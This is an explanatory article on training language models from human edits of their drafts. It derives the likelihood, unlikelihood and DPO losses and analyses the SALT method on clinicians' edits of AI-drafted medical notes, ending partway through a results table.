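# Training language models on human edits: likelihood, unlikelihood and direct preference optimisation

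## Human edits as training data, and the two basic losses

A language model is a program that continues text. People use language models to draft emails, summaries, medical notes and translations, and often correct the drafts before using them. Each correction produces a pair of texts, the model's original and the edited version that the person preferred. Developers can train the model on these pairs so that later drafts need less correction. The model can learn to imitate the edited text, to avoid the words that the person removed, or to raise the probability of the edited text relative to the original, as in direct preference optimisation (DPO). Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce a quantity called the loss, and each of these methods uses a different loss.

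### From scores to the probability of a text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the sum of the results. The probabilities are all positive and sum to 1, so increasing one token's logit lowers the probability of every other token.

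The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the tokens before it. If a model gives the five words of "patient takes one aspirin daily" the probabilities 0.2, 0.1, 0.05, 0.3 and 0.4, the sentence has probability 0.00012. For longer texts, the product can become too small for a computer to represent. For example, 200 tokens at 0.5 each give about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The natural logarithm of that product is about −139, which the same arithmetic can represent easily.

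Taking logarithms also turns the product into a sum, with one term for each token. This is important for edits because a trainer can then raise the probability of some tokens in a text and lower the probability of others.

### What an edit records

*Improving Summarization with Human Edits* (Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj, 2023) illustrates an edit with the aspirin sentence, which a user changes to "patient doesn't want to take aspirin". The user keeps two words ("patient" and "aspirin"), removes three ("takes", "one", "daily") and adds four ("doesn't", "want", "to", "take").

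A rating of two out of five would have marked the sentence down without showing where the fault was. A choice between two independently written summaries would hardly be more specific, since they might differ in every word and any of the differences could explain the choice. An edit can always be turned into a score, as Yao and colleagues point out, for instance by taking the percentage of the text that changed, but the edit can't be recovered from the score.

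Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, identify three kinds of feedback in an edit: a text to imitate, a preference for the edited version over the original, and a cost. The cost is the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the original into the edited version.

Edits are also cheap to collect. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) observe in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* that developers have to ask annotators to rank answers, whereas users edit because they need the text themselves. But edited pairs differ from ordinary preference data, in which the model typically generates both answers independently. In an edited pair, the model writes one version and a person revises it, so the two often share most of their words, and the edited one may contain phrases that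 the model would hardly ever write. Misra and colleagues stress that this difference affects both the theory of preference training and its results in practice.

### What an edit leaves unclear

An edit comes without an explanation. Someone who turns a paragraph into bullet points may always want bullet points, or only in notes to themselves. Gao and colleagues call such preferences latent, meaning that they vary with context, that users may not be fully aware of them, and that the edits expressing them can be interpreted in several ways. The same edit may also correct a mistake.

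Experts find it hard to separate the two motives even in single edits. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, used GPT-5.5 to sort edits of hospital summaries into "global" ones, which reflect clinicians in general, and "personal" ones. Its labels matched the majority verdict of nurse practitioners on 13 of 25 edits, close to chance for a two-way choice. The practitioners were unanimous on only 16 of the 25. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that the distinction is blurred and that even a better classifier would not separate the two kinds of edit completely.

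Human edits can also be hard to learn from because the editor may have information that the model's input lacks. Jeong and colleagues examined 30,000 patient encounters for which a commercial product had drafted notes from the recorded conversation. They estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contain at least one edit that the model's input does not support. The clinician may have seen a laboratory result, or heard something after the recording stopped. Such an edit can be correct and still be a bad training example, because the model could reproduce it only by making things up.

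They then measured the harm from training on such edits. Real clinicians' edits are not public, so they had GPT-5.5 rewrite model drafts to match the summaries that clinicians had written for the same hospital stays. They trained three small open models (Gemma-3-4B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B) to imitate the edited versions. The new summaries covered more of the clinicians' content, and Gemma's score for matching medical terms rose from 0.229 to 0.359. But accuracy against the patient's earlier notes fell in all three models, with Qwen dropping from 3.39 to 1.94 on a five-point scale. Undoing the unsupported edits before training kept much of the gain and largely prevented the loss of accuracy. The edits were simulated, and some facts may look unsupported only because the database lacks the relevant notes. Still, the experiment shows that training a model only to imitate edited text, without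 using the removed words, can make it less accurate.

An edited text may still have faults, because a user in a hurry may fix the worst sentence and leave the rest. Misra and colleagues note that the best response may then be far from the edited text, and a model that imitates the edited text learns its remaining faults too. Learning from preferences requires only the weaker assumption that the edited text is better than the original.

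The removed words are also ambiguous. Jeong and colleagues distinguish condensation from other clinical edits. When condensing, a clinician may cut words that were true, so a list of removed words will mix errors with surplus. Another type of edit, the correction of an omission, made up roughly 23 to 32% of the operations in their simulated data. A pure omission correction adds a missing fact and need not remove anything, so for some edits the list will be empty.

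### The likelihood loss

The likelihood loss of a token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives that token at its position. The loss is 0 when p is 1, about 0.69 when p is 0.5, and about 4.61 when p is 0.01. Minimising the loss makes the token more probable. The losses of all the tokens in a text add up to −log of the text's probability. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model with this loss on example texts.

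To see how hard the loss pushes on a token, one asks how fast it changes when the token's own logit z changes slightly. (Training really changes the model's parameters, and the logits move as a result, but the push on the logit is where the signal starts.) Write S for the sum that softmax divides by, so that p = exp(z)/S. Differentiating gives

dp/dz = exp(z)/S − (exp(z)/S)² = p − p² = p(1 − p).

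The derivative of −log p with respect to p is −1/p, and by the chain rule

d(−log p)/dz = −(1/p) × p(1 − p) = −(1 − p).

Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the token's logit with strength 1 − p, which is 0.5 at p = 0.5 and 0.99 at p = 0.01. It lowers the logit of every other token in the vocabulary with strength equal to that token's own probability, and these strengths also add up to 1 − p. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025) derives the same expressions, up to a weighting factor, for reinforcement learning.

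The likelihood loss therefore acts mostly on tokens the model found improbable. *GAW-PO* (2026), a paper on weighting tokens in preference training, notes that the gradient vanishes for tokens the model already predicts with confidence, so a few improbable tokens dominate the total. In an edited text, the kept words came from the model and will often have had a high probability, while the added words are more likely to be improbable. Much of the gradient from training on the edited text should thus come from the additions, even if nobody marks where they are.

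### The unlikelihood loss

The second loss started as a cure for repetition. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, observed that models trained only on likelihood tend to get stuck in loops when they always choose the most probable next token; one continuation about the languages in a song ended in the word "Portuguese" over and over. The authors kept the likelihood loss for the correct next token and added a term for tokens the model should avoid,

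−log(1 − p),

multiplied by an adjustable weight. In their basic version the tokens to avoid are those that have already appeared in the text, apart from the correct one. A second version has the model write a continuation and penalises the phrases that it repeats.

On Wikipedia articles, 44.2% of the four-word sequences in the ordinary model's continuations were repeats, against 0.6% in human text. Training with the basic version reduced this to 28.3%, and training with both versions reduced it to 5.8%. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, rose only from 25.64 to 26.72. When both models' continuations were generated with a more thorough search for probable text, human judges preferred the model trained with both versions to the ordinary one in 41 of 50 comparisons.

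The formula is not specific to repetition. Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, applied it to whole sentences that contradict something said earlier. Before this training, a neutral sentence was easier for their model to predict than a contradiction in only 18% of pairs, probably because a contradiction reuses so many of the same words. Afterwards, the figure was 78%. The perplexity of contradictions rose from 12.5 to 248.9, while that of ordinary dialogue rose only from 11.4 to 11.9. This is closer to the case of edits, since the training data contained examples of both what to write and what not to write. Yao and colleagues also list a 2021 paper by Cao and Wang that applied the idea to factual errors.

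The push follows from the same steps as before. The derivative of −log(1 − p) with respect to p is 1/(1 − p), so

d(−log(1 − p))/dz = (1/(1 − p)) × p(1 − p) = p.

The unlikelihood loss lowers an unwanted token's logit with a gradient of size p, where p is the token's probability. At p = 0.5 the gradient is 0.5, the same size as the likelihood loss's. At p = 0.01 it is only 0.01, so the loss barely changes the logit once the token has become rare.

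Papers disagree somewhat about how safe this loss is when p is close to 1. *Negative Self-Distillation* (2026), which adapts unlikelihood training to reasoning, calls it catastrophic for tokens such as punctuation and spaces, because the loss grows without limit and makes training unstable. *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) locates the instability in the tokens other than the penalised one. Each of these, with probability q, gets an upward push of q × p/(1 − p), and p/(1 − p) has no upper limit.

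The unlikelihood loss, −log(1 − p), grows without limit as the probability p of the unwanted token approaches 1, and a careless calculation of it may overflow. The gradient on the logits stays bounded. Each other token's logit is pushed up by p/(1 − p) times that token's probability, and these probabilities add up to 1 − p, so the upward pushes add up to p, which cannot exceed 1. The loss still has a serious problem, because it pushes down hardest on the tokens to which the model gives the highest probability, and many of these are ordinary words that belong where they are. When an edit deletes a phrase, a comma inside it can be pushed down harder than the wrong diagnosis next to it.

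### Reversing the likelihood loss

A simpler way to discourage a token is to flip the sign of the likelihood loss and minimise log p. Researchers often call this gradient ascent, because it increases the loss that training normally reduces. It is easy to confuse with unlikelihood, since both make the token less probable. But its gradient with respect to the token's logit is 1 − p, so the push downwards grows as p falls.

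| Loss to minimise | Push on the token's own logit | At p = 0.5 | At p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, −log p | up, 1 − p | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| Unlikelihood, −log(1 − p) | down, p | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Reversed likelihood, log p | down, 1 − p | 0.5 | 0.99 |

Suppose that training takes one step of exactly this size on the token's logit and leaves the other logits unchanged. From p = 0.5, both discouraging losses lower the token's probability to about 0.38. From p = 0.01, unlikelihood lowers it to 0.0099 and reversed likelihood to 0.0037. Each further step of reversed likelihood divides the probability by about 2.7. The unlikelihood loss, −log(1 − p), cannot fall below 0, but the reversed likelihood loss, log p, has no lower bound, so the model can keep reducing it without limit by making an already improbable token even less probable.

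Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, applied the reversed loss on its own to try to make a model forget part of its training data, in this case biographies of fictitious authors. The model's general usefulness quickly dropped to zero and its answers turned into gibberish. They attribute the collapse to the fact that each training step still changes the model by about the same amount even after it has stopped predicting the unwanted text.

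Reversed likelihood can work if something else limits it. He and Glass (2019), in *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation*, used it to stop small dialogue models from producing malicious replies. On one dataset, 16.4% of the malicious replies on the training list could be triggered by some input. Training reduced this to 0%, and reduced the rate on a separate list from 12.6% to 2%, with almost no change in perplexity. But they mixed in ordinary likelihood training throughout and stopped lowering a reply's likelihood as soon as it no longer met their criterion, which limited a loss that otherwise has no lower bound.

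As a side effect, the model became unlikely to use frequent words from the malicious sentences, such as "you" and "are", in normal conversation. In a related experiment that penalised replies the model gave too often, the model had trouble ending its sentences, because every penalised reply contained the end-of-sentence token. He and Glass had to protect the most common words from the penalty and weaken it for the end-of-sentence token. Training on edits requires the same care with deleted words, because people delete common words along with wrong ones.

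### What the removed words could add

Imitating the edited text already discourages some of the removed words. In the aspirin example, both versions begin with "patient", then the original continues with "takes" and the edited text with "doesn't". The likelihood loss on "doesn't" raises that word and, through softmax, pushes "takes" down with a strength equal to p, the probability of "takes". Adding an unlikelihood loss on "takes" with weight α increases the total downward push to p(1 + α) in the gradient that Welleck and colleagues derive. With equal weights (α = 1), unlikelihood therefore doubles the existing push at the first changed word.

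The two texts diverge after that word. "Daily" follows "patient takes one aspirin", a sequence that does not occur in the edited text, so imitation affects it only indirectly, through parameters that the model uses in all contexts. Unlikelihood acts on "daily" directly, but it is less clear that it should, because "daily" is a sensible continuation of "patient takes one aspirin" and the mistake came earlier.

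The gradients alone don't show whether the additional signal outweighs such misplaced penalties. Yao and colleagues expected that it would, and their method, SALT, lowers the probability of removed words while raising that of kept and added ones. Their experiments and the later ones test whether training on the removed words adds anything to imitating the edited text.

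## How direct preference optimisation treats an edited pair

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also trains on both versions of a text, but it compares them whole and needs no record of which words changed. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler way to achieve the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a separate reward model to predict which of two answers people prefer. They then have the language model write answers and adjust it so that the reward model scores its answers higher. DPO replaces both stages with a single loss on pairs of texts.

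### From choices to rewards

The derivation starts with a model of how people choose. The Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, gives each text y a score r(y), its reward, and turns the difference between two rewards into a probability. For an edited text E and an original O written for the same input,

P(E preferred to O) = exp(r(E)) / (exp(r(E)) + exp(r(O))) = σ(r(E) − r(O)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the sigmoid function. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. To apply DPO to edits, one treats each correction as a choice of this kind, which the edited text won.

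An edit shows which text is preferred, but not by how much. A clinician who corrects a dose and one who deletes a comma each produce a pair with one preferred text. In *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024) object that DPO ignores how much better the preferred text is. Their variant requires the gap between the two rewards to exceed an offset, which is larger for pairs with a larger known difference in quality. When they trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, the variant produced most or all of the best trade-offs between reward and distance from the starting model. Edits rarely come with a measure of quality that could set the offset, and the length of an edit would be a poor substitute because one changed digit can matter more than a rewritten paragraph.

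### A reward with a penalty for change

If the rewards were known, a developer could train the model to write texts with the highest average reward. It might then drift into strange text that happens to score well. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for departing from the reference model, the frozen copy from before preference training. The quantity to maximise is

average of r(y) − β × average of log(p(y)/p_ref(y)),

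where p(y) is the probability that the model in training gives to text y, p_ref(y) is the reference model's probability for it, and both averages run over texts that the model in training writes. The second average is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models. It is zero when they agree and positive otherwise, and β sets the price of each unit of it.

This problem has an exact solution. Putting both terms under one average and taking out −β gives

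−β × average of log[ p(y) / (p_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)) ].

The expression below p(y) is not yet a probability, because it does not sum to 1 over all texts. Dividing it by its sum, Z, gives a proper distribution,

p*(y) = p_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

and the quantity to maximise becomes β log Z minus β times the KL divergence between p and p*. Training cannot change Z, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best possible model is p* itself. It is the reference model with every text's probability multiplied by exp(r(y)/β) and then rescaled. If one text's reward exceeds another's by β, the odds between them rise by a factor of e, about 2.7. With a smaller β, the same difference in reward moves the model further.

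Nobody can compute Z, which sums over every text the model could write. Rafailov and colleagues avoid it by solving the equation for the reward:

r(y) = β log(p*(y)/p_ref(y)) + β log Z.

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both texts answer the same input, so they share the same Z, and the term disappears. What remains contains only probabilities that a language model can calculate. Replacing p* with the model in training gives the DPO loss:

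L = −log σ( β log[p(E)/p_ref(E)] − β log[p(O)/p_ref(O)] ).

The direct preference optimisation loss has the same form as the likelihood loss, −log p, but p is now the probability that the person chooses the edited text over the original. The two terms inside σ are the implicit rewards of the two texts. Reward accuracy is the share of pairs in which the edited text has the higher implicit reward.

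The derivation assumes that the model can represent any distribution over texts, including p*. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example of what can go wrong when it can't. Three possible answers have rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the model has a single adjustable parameter. Changing it to raise the first answer's probability lowers the second's. If nearly all comparisons are between the first answer and the third, DPO raises the first answer's probability and so lowers that of the second, which is the best answer. The average reward falls, even with unlimited data that fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly. A real language model is far more flexible, so the example shows that this failure is possible but not how common it is. It also shows that the result can depend on which texts people compare, and an editor compares only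 the model's draft with a revision of it.

### The gradient and its weight

Write m for the margin, the difference between the two implicit rewards. The derivative of −log σ(m) with respect to m is −(1 − σ(m)), which equals −σ(−m). By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters is

−β × σ(−m) × [gradient of log p(E) − gradient of log p(O)].

Training moves against this gradient, so it raises the log-probability of the edited text and lowers that of the original. The bracket combines ordinary likelihood on the edited text with reversed likelihood on the original, both losses from the previous section. DPO does not use the formula −log(1 − p).

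The factor σ(−m) distinguishes DPO from a plain sum of those two losses. It is the probability, under the implicit rewards, that the person would have preferred the original. At the start, the trained model and the reference model are identical, so for every pair m is 0, the factor is 0.5, and the loss is log 2, about 0.693. If training brings m to 2, the factor falls to 0.12 and the pair has little further influence. If other training examples push m down to −2, the factor rises to 0.88. The reference model affects the gradient only through this factor.

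Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024) point out in *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* that DPO's strongest updates go to pairs that the trained model orders worse than the reference model did, even though some of these pairs may be mislabelled or ambiguous. Edits can easily produce such pairs. If one user changes "one" to "two" and another makes the opposite change in a similar note, learning from either edit increases the weight on the other. Houliston and colleagues reduced the influence of pairs with uncertain rewards, which improved on ordinary DPO in tests with GPT-2 Medium, a small 2019 model, on dialogue data.

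### What β controls

β appears twice in the gradient. As a multiplier it scales every update, but the optimisers commonly used to train language models rescale gradients and largely undo this. Its effect inside σ(−m) matters more, because it determines how far the model must move before the weight falls.

For the weight to fall from 0.5 to 0.25, the margin must reach log 3, so the odds of the edited text against the original must grow by a factor of 3^(1/β) relative to the reference model. That factor is 9 at β = 0.5 and 59,049 at β = 0.1. At β = 0.1, two texts that differ in 100 places can reach it if the odds at each place shift by about 12%, but if they differ in a single word, the entire change has to come from that word and whatever follows it. If the change per word is similar, then for the same β, DPO will keep giving a small edit a large weight long after the weight on a pair of unrelated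 texts would have fallen.

The weight approaches zero as the margin grows but never reaches it. Each pair has a single preference label, so a larger margin always lowers the loss, and no finite margin minimises it. According to Houliston and colleagues, DPO's known tendency to overfit comes partly from this regime, in which training makes an already improbable rejected text even less probable.

Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarising Reddit posts. More recently, *GAW-PO* tested seven values from 0.2 down to 0.002 on Olmo 3 7B, an open model from 2025, with about 209,000 preference pairs. DPO's average score over 11 benchmarks in mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering was highest at about 0.02. The score dropped sharply at smaller values, and at 0.002 the model had lost almost all of its ability on these tests. The pairs were not human edits,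 so the best β for edits may differ.

### The DPO paper's "unlikelihood" baseline

Rafailov and colleagues also tested a simpler method that raises the probability of the preferred text and lowers that of the rejected one without the weight σ(−m). They called it "unlikelihood" and allowed a coefficient between 0 and 1 on the lowering term. They used it in an experiment on writing positive film reviews, but left it out of their summarisation and dialogue experiments because its output there was mostly meaningless (one sample summary in their appendix degenerates into "when when when").

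The appendix of Rafailov and colleagues' paper defines the unlikelihood baseline as maximising the log-probability of the preferred response and minimising the log-probability of the rejected one. The second part is reversed likelihood, log p, applied to the whole rejected text, and not Welleck and colleagues' loss, −log(1 − p), as the name suggests. Rafailov and colleagues blame the baseline's failure on minimising likelihood without constraint, which fits the collapse that Zhang and colleagues later found with reversed likelihood.

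With a coefficient of 1, the baseline's gradient is a constant times the bracketed term in DPO's gradient. The comparison is therefore good evidence that this term needs a weight that shrinks as the model learns, but not evidence against −log(1 − p), the loss that SALT applies to removed words.

### One changed word

The two texts in an edited pair share most of their words, which the general derivation does not account for. Yao and colleagues argue that DPO therefore suits edits poorly, because it "penalizes the entire rejected summary" even though most of its words also appear in the edited one. GAW-PO makes a similar criticism about preference pairs in general. Whether the criticism is right depends on where the shared words are.

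Take the original "patient takes one aspirin daily" and suppose a clinician changes "one" to "two". Like a text's log-probability, the margin is a sum over tokens. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) writes it out in this form and notes that the same β multiplies every term, whatever the token. Treating each word as one token, the pair looks like this:

| Edited / original | Words before it | Effect on the margin |
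|---|---|---|
| patient / patient | the same | cancels exactly |
| takes / takes | the same | cancels exactly |
| two / one | the same | direct contrast |
| aspirin / aspirin | "… takes two" / "… takes one" | need not cancel |
| daily / daily | "… two aspirin" / "… one aspirin" | need not cancel |

Suppose training then raises the probability of "two" from 0.1 to 0.2, lowers that of "one" from 0.6 to 0.3, and leaves the probabilities at all other positions unchanged. The log-probability of the edited text rises by log 2, about 0.693, and that of the original falls by the same amount. With β = 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.069 and −0.069, the margin is 0.139, and σ(0.139) is about 0.535. The loss falls from 0.693 to −log 0.535, about 0.626, and the weight on the pair falls only from 0.5 to 0.465.

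The model still gives "one" a higher probability than "two", 0.3 against 0.2. The loss has fallen anyway because it measures change from the reference model, and the ratio of "two" to "one" has risen from 1/6 to 2/3. The loss depends only on this ratio, so it would be the same if the probabilities of "two" and "one" had dropped to 0.02 and 0.03. The clinician's word would then be five times less likely than under the reference model, a small case of likelihood displacement.

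At the first changed word, "two" and "one" follow the same context, so they share the sum that softmax divides by, and log p(two) − log p(one) is the difference between their logits. DPO therefore raises the logit of "two" and lowers that of "one" with equal strength, β × σ(−m), which is 0.05 at the start of training. It puts no direct push on any other word. Imitating the edited text would raise the logit of "two" with strength 0.9, lower that of "one" with strength 0.6 and lower those of all the other words with a combined strength of 0.3. DPO thus makes a cleaner contrast between the edited and original words here than imitation does, without anyone having to mark where the text changed.

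### The shared opening

"Patient" and "takes" have the same probability in both texts, because the same words precede them. Their terms in the margin therefore cancel, as do their gradients, at every stage of training and for any β. DPO does not penalise these words in the rejected text, contrary to the objection that it penalises the whole text.

The cancellation also has a drawback, since DPO does not reinforce the shared opening either. A person who leaves the start of a draft alone has in effect approved it, and likelihood training on the edited text would make any improbable words there more probable. Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) derive the cancellation token by token in *TAB-PO* and note that DPO does not correct the model's uncertainty about these words.

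The probability of the shared opening can still change, even though it cancels exactly. The model uses the same parameters at every position, so an update caused by "two" and "one" can also change the probability of "takes", by the same amount in both texts. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) analyses pairs that differ only in their last token, in a simplified model where only the final layer learns. In this setting, the longer the shared opening, the more likely the log-probabilities of both texts are to rise or fall together.

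### The shared ending

The objection has some force for words after the first change. DPO raises the probability of "aspirin" after "patient takes two", as in the edited text, and lowers it after "patient takes one", as in the original. Yet the clinician did not object to the word, and "patient takes one aspirin" is good English.

The loss can even fall when the model changes the probability of a word that appears in both versions. Suppose the reference model gives "aspirin" a probability of 0.5 after "patient takes one". If training lowers this to 0.4, on top of the changes already described, the loss falls from 0.626 to 0.616. The model separates the two versions better, but what it has learned about "aspirin" is useless. If the probability of "aspirin" had changed by the same factor in both contexts, the loss would have stayed at 0.626.

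How much of the penalty remains depends on how similarly the model represents the contexts. "Takes one" and "takes two" are close, so the opposing parameter updates should largely offset each other. They would offset less if the edit had changed "takes" to "refuses". The position of the edit also matters, because only the tokens before the first change cancel exactly. In a 200-token note, nine tokens cancel if the first change is at the tenth token, and 189 cancel if it is at the 190th. In the earlier edit to "patient doesn't want to take aspirin", only "patient" cancels.

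Fodeh and colleagues call the result gradient dilution, meaning that updates go to tokens unrelated to the mistake. They studied models that extract information from text as structured records, where a correct and an incorrect output may differ in a single label. The tokens that determine correctness made up about 20% of the output for a set of messages between patients and clinicians, and 13% for a set of scientific abstracts. They measured the gradients and found that, under DPO and its variants, a visible share went to brackets, quotation marks and field names.

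The paper's own method adds a likelihood loss on the tokens of the correct output that the model finds improbable. On the clinical messages, Qwen2.5-7B's main labelling score was 77.4 out of 100 before preference training, 75.7 after DPO and 81.9 after the new method. For Llama-3.1-8B, DPO added 0.3 points and the new method added 3.9. The incorrect outputs were made by deliberate, minimal changes to correct ones, so the pairs resemble small edits in form. But the added loss also raises the probability of uncertain words in the shared opening and keeps preferred words from becoming less likely, so we can't attribute all of the gains to fixing dilution.

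GAW-PO tests the objection more directly. Before training, it compares the gradient of each rejected token with the gradients of preferred texts, and reduces the penalty on tokens where it would interfere with learning from the preferred texts. At β = 0.1, this raised the average benchmark score of Olmo 3 7B from 41.0 with DPO to 42.0, although the score on one set of difficult science questions fell from 33.3 to 29.8. At β = 0.002, where DPO collapsed, the reweighted version reached 47.8, higher than DPO scored at any β tested. Random or uniform weights with the same average did worse, so a weaker penalty alone does not explain the gain. Penalising useful words in rejected texts thus seems to contribute to DPO's fragility, at least for ordinary preference pairs.

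Yao and colleagues suggest a simpler fix for edits: counting only the removed words in the rejected text. In the aspirin example, the negative side of the loss would then contain only "one". The loss would no longer penalise "aspirin" and "daily", but the opening words "patient" and "takes" would no longer cancel, because they would count only on the positive side. DPO would start to reinforce them, as likelihood training does. GAW-PO's weights would have a similar but milder effect, since they lie between about 0.27 and 0.73 and apply only to the rejected text. Either change would bring DPO closer to SALT.

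## Clinicians' edits to AI-written medical notes

Yao and colleagues tested SALT on medical notes that doctors and scribes had corrected during their ordinary work. The notes came from Abridge, a company whose software drafts them from recorded conversations between doctors and patients. Schloss and Selvaraj worked for Abridge, and Yao was an intern there. The doctors and scribes received no instructions about how to edit, so they made whatever corrections they thought worthwhile.

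### The notes and the edits

Abridge's software transcribes a recorded visit, sorts the utterances into the sections of a standard medical note, and writes a short summary of each group. The summariser was T5-small, a Google model with about 60 million parameters, which was very small even for 2023. Yao and colleagues had first trained it on an older collection of 63,000 conversations with summaries in the same format.

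One patient told the doctor that they had not really had any more chest pain. The model summarised this as "chest pain", and the editor changed it to "Denies chest pain." Elsewhere, the model wrote "Fish oil." and the editor added the dose, two capsules twice a day.

The edited collection covers 215 visits to 10 physicians. Yao and colleagues trained on 70 of the notes, ten from each of seven physicians, and kept the other 145 for evaluation. Each note consists of many short summaries, so the 70 notes produced 1,279 training examples, each with a conversation excerpt, an original summary and an edited summary. Another 2,915 examples were used for validation and testing. The paper doesn't report separate scores for the three physicians who contributed nothing to the training set, so it is unclear how much of what the models learned reflects the habits of the other seven rather than corrections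 any clinician would make.

The edits were light. On average, 6.17% of the tokens in an edited summary had no counterpart in the original. In every section of the note except the assessment, summaries average about 4 to 11 words, so 6% comes to less than one word per summary. Many training examples probably contain no added words. When the two versions are identical, there is nothing to penalise, and SALT reduces to ordinary likelihood training.

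### Aligning the two versions

Abridge's software did not log keystrokes, so Yao and colleagues had to work out afterwards which words the editor had kept. They used the Needleman-Wunsch algorithm, a 1970 method designed to compare proteins. It fills in a table with a row for each word of the original and a column for each word of the edited text. Each cell holds the best score for aligning the two texts up to those two words.

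There are three ways to reach a cell: pair the next word of the original with the next word of the edited text, skip a word of the original (a deletion), or skip a word of the edited text (an insertion). Pairs of identical words raise the score, and everything else lowers it. Once the table is full, the algorithm traces the best path back from the last cell to the first. Yao and colleagues give this alignment for their aspirin sentence:

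| Original | Edited | Result |
|---|---|---|
| patient | patient | kept |
| – | doesn't | inserted |
| – | want | inserted |
| – | to | inserted |
| takes | take | substituted |
| one | – | deleted |
| aspirin | aspirin | kept |
| daily | – | deleted |

The best alignment depends on the scores, which the paper doesn't specify. If a match counts +1 and every substitution, insertion or deletion counts −1, the alignment in the table scores −4. Pairing both "takes" and "one" with added words would score −3. In both alignments, only "patient" and "aspirin" have a match. SALT would treat the two identically because it uses only whether each word has a match.

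In practice the algorithm aligns tokens, which may be pieces of words. If the model's vocabulary split "takes" into "take" and "s", the algorithm could match "take" with the same word in the edited text and count only the "s" as removed.

Heavier edits are harder to align. Yao and colleagues warn that the algorithm may then pick out the wrong words, which training would reward or penalise. Mishra, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *SYNFAC-EDIT*, attribute some of SALT's weaker results with edits by GPT-3.5 to this problem, because GPT-3.5 tended to rewrite whole sentences. Recording changes as the user makes them would avoid the guesswork but require extra engineering.

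### The SALT loss

SALT has three aims: to make removed words less probable, to reinforce the words that the editor kept, and to make added words more probable. A loss that meets all three is

L = Σ −log p (kept tokens of the original)
 + α × Σ −log(1 − p) (removed tokens of the original)
 + Σ −log p (all tokens of the edited text),

where α is a positive weight and p is the model's probability for a token, given the conversation and the tokens before it in the same text.

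In the aspirin example, the loss lowers the probability of "takes", "one" and "daily" in the original text and raises the probability of "patient" and "aspirin". It also raises the probability of all six words in the edited text. "Patient" has the same context in both texts, so the likelihood loss applies to it twice. "Aspirin" becomes more probable after both "patient takes one" and "patient doesn't want to take", whereas DPO would make it less probable after "patient takes one".

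Reinforcing the words an editor kept from the original has a drawback when the editor only inserts text. In the chest pain example, the alignment marks "chest" and "pain" as kept, so SALT raises the probability that the summary begins with "chest". The edited text raises the probability that it begins with "Denies". These two probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so the sum −log p(chest) − log p(Denies) is smallest when each is 0.5. With equal weights, SALT therefore trains the model to repeat the mistake about half the time. Likelihood training on the edited text alone would push the probability of "Denies" towards 1.

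The three clinical edits that the paper gives as examples only add words. Leaving out the likelihood term for the original would remove the conflict. So would applying that term only to kept words before the first change, because their context is the same in both texts.

### The sign of the penalty

The paper's formulas do not make SALT work as intended. They define the unlikelihood loss as −log(1 − p), which training should minimise, but the appendix gives this loss a weight of −1 for removed tokens. The product is log(1 − p), which equals −0.69 at p = 0.5 and −4.61 at p = 0.99. Minimising it makes the removed tokens more probable, and because it has no lower bound, training could keep reducing it indefinitely.

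The formula for the edited text has a different fault. It applies the unlikelihood loss to the added tokens, which should get the likelihood loss. Changing the sign of the weight can't repair both formulas. With a weight of −1 throughout, training raises the probability of both removed and added tokens, and with +1 it lowers both. Even with a weight of −1, the push on an added token would equal its probability p, so it would be weakest for the improbable tokens, where it is needed most.

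Mishra and colleagues restate the loss with likelihood on the added tokens, which fixes the second fault. Their formula still subtracts the term for removed tokens inside a bracket preceded by a minus sign, so it too makes those tokens more likely unless their weight is negative.

A weight of −1 would make sense if the program multiplied it by the ordinary likelihood loss. The result would be log p, the reversed likelihood loss, which discourages removed words. The paper's code repository, zonghai-yao's *LearnFromHumanEdit*, has a separate training script for SALT and installs minineedle, a package for Needleman-Wunsch alignment, but its instructions do not give the loss or its weights. The paper and these instructions do not show whether the experiments used unlikelihood or reversed likelihood on the removed words. Training is unlikely to have raised the probability of these words, because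 models trained on them later used fewer of them.

### Likelihood, unlikelihood and both

Yao and colleagues took the T5-small model they had trained on the older conversations and trained it further on the edits in several ways. They compared the new summaries with the edited ones using two scores. ROUGE-1 measures the overlap in single words on a scale from 0 to 100. The other score measures the overlap in medical concepts, which a program extracts from both texts using the UMLS, a large catalogue of medical terms.

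| Training on the edits | ROUGE-1 | Medical concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood on the edited text | 57.77 ± 0.28 | 61.02 ± 1.06 |
| Unlikelihood on the original | 57.57 ± 0.66 | 61.09 ± 1.33 |
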